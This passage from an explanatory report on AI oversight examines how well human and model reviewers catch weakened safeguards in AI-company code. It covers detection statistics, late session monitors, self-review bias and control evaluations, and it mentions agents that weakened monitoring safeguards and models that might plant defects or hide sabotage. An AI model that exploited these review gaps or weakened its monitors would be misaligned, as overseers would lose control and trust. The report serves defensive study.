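A vague warning after the review may have come too late to help much. In a second experiment, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (*Less is More*, 2022) gave some reviewers their instructions at the start. The 150 participants reviewed 160 lines of code with two flaws. The code wrote users' passwords to an error log and protected stored passwords with a method that attackers can break.

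| Instructions | Found the password leak | Found the weak protection |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 1 of 33 | 7 of 33 |
| Look for security problems | 19 of 41 | 25 of 41 |
| Also work through a general checklist | 16 of 35 | 20 of 35 |
| Also work through a checklist fitted to the change | 19 of 41 | 28 of 41 |

Asking people to look for security problems raised the detection rate for the leak from 3% to 46%. The checklists made no significant further difference, even the one that listed only items relevant to the code. The one person who found the leak without any instruction worked at a bank that emails its staff about sensitive information in logs. Three of those who missed the weak protection said finding it wasn't their responsibility.

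This fits what developers say about their own habits. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) interviewed 10 developers and surveyed 182, and found that most did not immediately mention security when describing what they focus on in a review. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues, 2013) tested reviews that did focus on security. According to Braz and colleagues, detection was still fairly low, and Edmundson and colleagues thought it might take several reviewers to find a flaw.

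Code review finds real vulnerabilities. *Identifying the characteristics of vulnerable code changes* (2014) examined 267,046 review requests from ten open-source projects and identified 413 vulnerable changes, or about one in 650. But review records can't show how many vulnerable changes reviewers unknowingly approved.

People don't seem to be any more careful with code written by AI. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), 14 participants worked with an AI coding assistant, and only two caught security problems that nobody had pointed out to them. One saw that the assistant's code took the user's identity from the request itself, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. The other asked the assistant about further security concerns, and it named one the participant hadn't thought of. The remaining 12 either didn't check for security or were satisfied with code that still had vulnerabilities.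 The sample is small, and the participants were writing software with an assistant rather than reviewing a finished pull request.

These rates may not apply to an AI company. Its engineers know their own codebase, and they would probably take a change to a monitor more seriously than an online experiment. In the 2022 study, two security engineers who tried the task beforehand each found both flaws. But nobody had tried to hide the flaws in these experiments, and participants had only one short change to read. An engineer who reviews 20 pull requests a day may well do worse.

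Reading the record of an agent's work instead of its code is also difficult. Scale AI's *Detecting and Evaluating Agent Sabotage* reports that people looking for sabotage in transcripts from the SHADE-Arena test described earlier spent an average of 103 minutes on each one and scored 0.65, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best model scored 0.87. The models tested were from 2025, and newer ones may well have widened the gap.

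### The agent's explanation and the late monitor

A person who reviews an agent's code normally also reads what the agent wrote about it. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* that this makes the review less independent. The team, which includes researchers from the University of Oxford and SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, applied three safety analysis methods to an imaginary AI company that uses coding agents. The methods are meant for complex systems such as aircraft and nuclear plants, where accidents can happen even when no single part has failed.

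Carlucci and colleagues argue that the explanation given for a code change sets the reviewer's expectations. A reviewer who has just read "port launcher, update tests" will check whether the code ports the launcher, but is less likely to ask what else a launcher should do. They think this affects careful reviewers as well as hurried ones.

The argument is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it. A company could test it by giving all its reviewers the code and only half of them the explanation. If the explanation reduced the detection rate from 46% to 30%, the company would need about 140 reviewers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

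The second problem is timing. Carlucci and colleagues point out that the monitor's assessment of the agent's session may reach the reviewer after the merge, because Anthropic and OpenAI had both described monitoring that runs once a session is over. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code* puts the delay at OpenAI at about 30 minutes, which is long enough for someone to approve a small change. Some sessions may get no assessment. METR and Redwood Research estimated that between 75% and 94% of the internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*.

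Monitoring has become faster since then, and Anthropic's online monitor now checks actions in advance. This would help less with a missing line, because writing a new file without a monitor looks like any other edit. A developer could refuse to merge a change to a safeguard until the assessment of the whole session arrives. If such changes are rare, waiting 30 minutes for each one would cause little delay overall.

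The third problem takes months to develop. Agents write code, tests and documentation, which later agents read to learn how the codebase works and reviewers use to judge what is normal. If the agents have a consistent blind spot, it will end up in the tests that are supposed to reveal it. Suppose agents tend to forget that monitors can stall. Their tests won't cover stalled monitors either, and after a year a reviewer who compares a new monitor with ten existing ones will find that it looks like the others.

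A new model may change the agents' behaviour overnight, while the monitor and the reviewers' expectations still fit the old model. Carlucci and colleagues think this could happen when a company starts using a model internally before it has finished testing the model or has monitors suited to it.

The analysis relies on public documents, so it describes how companies say they work. The researchers haven't confirmed that any of these problems occur, and they present them as possibilities for companies to check. One of their methods assumes that nobody is deliberately working against the controls, so a model that deliberately misled reviewers could make things worse than the analysis suggests. The researchers dropped a scenario in which the control infrastructure itself deteriorates because it came down to ordinary software quality management, which is mildly encouraging for a developer with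 good engineering habits and honest models.

### Models as reviewers

A model can read far more code than a person can, and it doesn't get tired. OpenAI has a model review every pull request, and *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) explains how the company trained it. Earlier automated reviewers were mostly given only the diff and perhaps a little surrounding code. GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it had access to the whole repository and could run the code. Further training for code review improved the results again.

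A reviewer's access matters a great deal for catching missing protections. A reviewer that sees only the four lines of the new launcher cannot tell that the old one attached a monitor. If it can search the repository, it can find every other place where the company starts a job and ask why this one is different. It could also start a job and see whether any monitoring records appear.

However, OpenAI didn't design its reviewer to catch as many problems as possible. It accepted missing some of them in return for fewer false alarms, because developers ignore a tool that wastes their time. Trębacz and colleagues say a comment is worth making if

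*P* × *S* − *V* − (1 − *P*) × *F* > 0,

where *P* is the chance that the comment is right, *S* is the cost it saves if so, *V* is the cost of checking it, and *F* is the harm done by a false alarm. This means that *P* has to be greater than (*V* + *F*)/(*S* + *F*).

With invented figures of half an hour each for *V* and *F*, if an ordinary bug takes ten hours to fix later, the reviewer should mention a problem when it is at least 9.5% sure. If a hole in the permission system is as bad as losing 200 hours, the threshold falls to 0.5%. A reviewer with the right threshold for most of the codebase will therefore report too few problems in safeguards. OpenAI's reviewer accepts separate instructions for particular packages or repositories, so a developer could tell it to use a much lower threshold there. Almost all of the extra reports would be false alarms, which people would tolerate only if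 the code covered by those instructions were small and seldom changed.

Half an hour may also be too little time to check a comment. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) described several occasions when the model's comment on her code looked wrong, and it took her an hour of close study to realise that the model was right. Less patient engineers would presumably have dismissed some of those comments. She also said that people at OpenAI were starting to treat the model's approval as a sign that code was safe to deploy.

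OpenAI uses the same underlying model for its coding agent and its code reviewer. In tests on known bugs, the reviewer found fewer in the agent's code than in code written by people, and the gap was larger when it had less time to think. Trębacz and colleagues caution that the test covered only bugs that people had already found. In everyday use, 46% of the reviewer's comments on pull requests written entirely by the agent led authors to change their code, compared with 53% on those written by people. OpenAI takes this as a sign that the reviewer is similarly effective on both, but admits that it has no direct way to tell whether the model is learning to avoid its own checks.

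How a developer asks for the review also matters. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested ten models and found that they judge their own work too favourably when they assess it in the conversation where they wrote it. In one test, models wrote fixes for real software bugs and rated their correctness. They rated a working fix above a broken one 99% of the time when they saw the fix in a new conversation, 92% when they were asked in a follow-up message after writing it, and 89% when they wrote and rated it in the same reply. In another test, models were five times as likely to approve an insecure change when they had just written it.

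Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference, so the bias seems to come from the structure of the conversation. More reasoning didn't reliably reduce the bias. A developer can remedy it simply by starting a new conversation and presenting the code there. But a developer that tests its reviewer on a fixed set of examples written by people or other models may never notice the problem, because the bias is much weaker on those. The experiments used short, simple tasks, and Khullar and colleagues don't know how large the effect is in long sessions.

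A model that reviews its own code in a new conversation has no new knowledge, but it may still catch flaws that it introduced. *Broken by Default* (April 2026) took 89 pieces of AI-written code that a mathematical tool had proved to be vulnerable, and asked the model that wrote each one to review it. The models recognised 70 (78.7%) as vulnerable, so they evidently knew enough to avoid most of these flaws but hadn't used that knowledge when writing. This makes a separate review worthwhile even if the reviewer is a copy of the model that wrote the code. However, all 89 pieces were vulnerable, so a model that called everything vulnerable would have scored 100%.

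Both studies concern unintentional errors, so they don't show whether a copy would report a flaw that the author planted on purpose.

### What a second review adds

Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of harmful changes, which is close to the result in *Broken by Default* but well above the rates for people. If a second reviewer also catches 80%, and their misses are independent of the first reviewer's, 4% of harmful changes (20% of 20%) get past both. If the second reviewer misses exactly the same changes as the first, 20% still get through.

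The table repeats the calculation for lower detection rates. The middle column sets the correlation to 0.5 in the correlation formula from the discussion of two safeguards with one author.

| Share that one review catches | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, if partly correlated | Missed by both, if they miss the same changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (invented) | 4% | 12% | 20% |
| 46% (people told to look for security problems) | 29% | 42% | 54% |
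| 33% (Anthropic's automated reviewer, on past bugs) | 44% | 56% | 67% |
| 3% (people told nothing) | 94% | 96% | 97% |

A second review doesn't help much unless the first is reasonably good. One reviewer who isn't thinking about security would catch about 3% of flaws like the password leak, and two would catch about 6%, while a single reviewer asked to look for such flaws would catch 46%. It would take about 20 uninstructed reviewers to match that, though the 3% is based on a single success and could easily be off by a few points.

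Full independence is also hard to achieve, even between reviewers who never speak to each other. If every reviewer catches the 60% of harmful changes that are easy, and has an even chance of catching each of the 40% that are hard, then each reviewer catches 80% overall. But two reviewers will both miss a quarter of the hard changes, which is 10% of all harmful changes, rather than the 4% they would both miss if their errors were independent. Missing protections are probably among the changes that nearly every reviewer finds hard to catch.

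The difference can determine whether a frontier model is worth using. If there is a 10% chance that the model plants a defect, as in the earlier example, a single review that catches 80% of defects leaves a 2% chance of a hidden one. In the 100-day project, the model was worth using only if that chance was below 1%. A fully independent second review would lower it to 0.4%, while the reviewers with the shared hard cases would lower it only to 1%. Neither pair of reviews would meet the 0.2% limit for a defect five times as bad as having no safeguard. The second review would also use up some of the two days that the frontier model saved.

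Outside evaluators are one source of independent review. The Straits Times reports in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* that METR and Redwood Research found flaws in the system, which OpenAI says it has fixed, though the evaluators haven't verified this. OpenAI's staff and its automated reviewer had presumably already looked at much of the system's code.

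### What control evaluations can show

A developer could try to measure how often review catches a weakened safeguard by running a control evaluation, in which a model is told to damage a safeguard and its code is then reviewed. Tests of this kind on backdoored code generally suggest that review by a weaker model reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, and that the result depends on how much more capable the model writing the code is than the one reviewing it.

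The chance of a hidden defect is *a* × *m*, where *a* is how often the model tries to plant one and *m* is how often review misses the attempt. In a control evaluation, the tester has the model try every time, so *a* is 100% and the result is an estimate of *m*. If review misses 20% of attempts, the real chance of a hidden defect could be 2% if the model would try one time in ten, or 0.02% if it would try one time in a thousand. The evaluation can't show which figure is closer because it doesn't measure how often the model would try outside the test.

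Researchers who build such tests mostly accept this. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, they say their results show what a model can do in particular circumstances, even if it wouldn't necessarily misbehave in ordinary use. The article also describes a report in which the UK AI Security Institute complained that many people exaggerate what such results mean.

Finding *a* requires a test without the instruction, and the model may recognise that it is being tested. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in an international review of AI safety research, warn that it has become more common for models to recognise tests.

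The main attraction of control evaluations is that a developer doesn't have to judge the model's intentions if *m* is low enough. If review missed only 0.5% of attempts, the chance of a hidden defect would stay below the 1% limit even for a model that always tried to insert one. But no miss rate for people or models in the studies above is close to 0.5%, and at 20% the developer still has to judge the model's intentions.

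The estimate of *m* could be wrong too, because a model told to plant flaws may plant cruder ones than a model with its own reasons would, or may not try very hard. The test also covers only deliberate damage. OpenAI's agents weakened two safeguards in October without anyone telling them to attack anything, and a reviewer who is good at spotting backdoors might approve a tidy migration that leaves out a monitor. A developer should therefore also test its reviewers on real mistakes from its past.

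### Rules for reviewing safeguard code

Reviewers' independence matters more than the number of approvals. At least one reviewer should be a person from outside the team that requested the change. If a model also reviews the code, it should work in a new conversation with access to the whole repository, and preferably come from a different model family than the model that wrote the code. The human reviewer should first read the requirements and list the protections the code ought to have, then read the code, and only then read the agent's explanation. This takes a few extra minutes, but comparing the list with the diff would make a missing monitor easier to notice.

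Whoever requests the review should ask directly which protections are missing. The experiments suggest this kind of instruction works better than a checklist, although they tested a general request to look for security problems, not this exact question.

Changes to safeguards should be small and separate from other work. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) calls it impractical, if not impossible, for a person to review more than 10,000 lines of complex code written by a more skilled programmer. The experiments used about 150 lines, and most people who weren't thinking about security still missed the flaws, so keeping a change small doesn't guarantee that a reviewer will catch a problem. But with 150 lines, a reviewer can at least check every place where the new code replaces old code.

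Small changes can also add up to a large one that nobody reviewed. If ten pull requests each cut the share of actions that a monitor reads by 5%, each looks minor, but together they leave the monitor reading about 60% of what it did before. Carlucci and colleagues make a similar point about permissions, where reviewers look at each change and not at the total. Someone should compare each safeguard with its original requirements about once a month, reviewing the whole component as if it were a new pull request.

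A named person should be responsible for checking safeguards during code review. Carlucci and colleagues found four important jobs that the companies' public documents assign to nobody, including keeping access policies up to date and deciding when to pause or restrict a model. They also found that companies described controls such as sandboxes and command lists in some detail without saying who writes the rules behind them. The companies may have people for these jobs and not mention them. Still, reviewers who aren't sure who is responsible may act like the participants who thought security was somebody else's responsibility.

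Each safeguard should have one owner and a deputy, and the merge system should reject any change that neither has approved. The owner shouldn't approve changes they requested. Carlucci and colleagues also noticed that the documents authorize someone to widen a model's use but nobody to narrow it. The opposite arrangement makes sense for safeguards. Any reviewer should be able to block or undo a change alone, while loosening a safeguard should require approval from the owner and a second person.

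A developer can also test its own reviewers by occasionally submitting a change that lacks a protection and withdrawing it before the merge. If reviewers caught 40 out of 50 such changes, the true catch rate would probably be between 67% and 89%. If two people reviewed each change separately, the developer could also see how often they both miss the same one. The owner should know about the test so that the change can't reach the live system by accident, and someone else should therefore review it.
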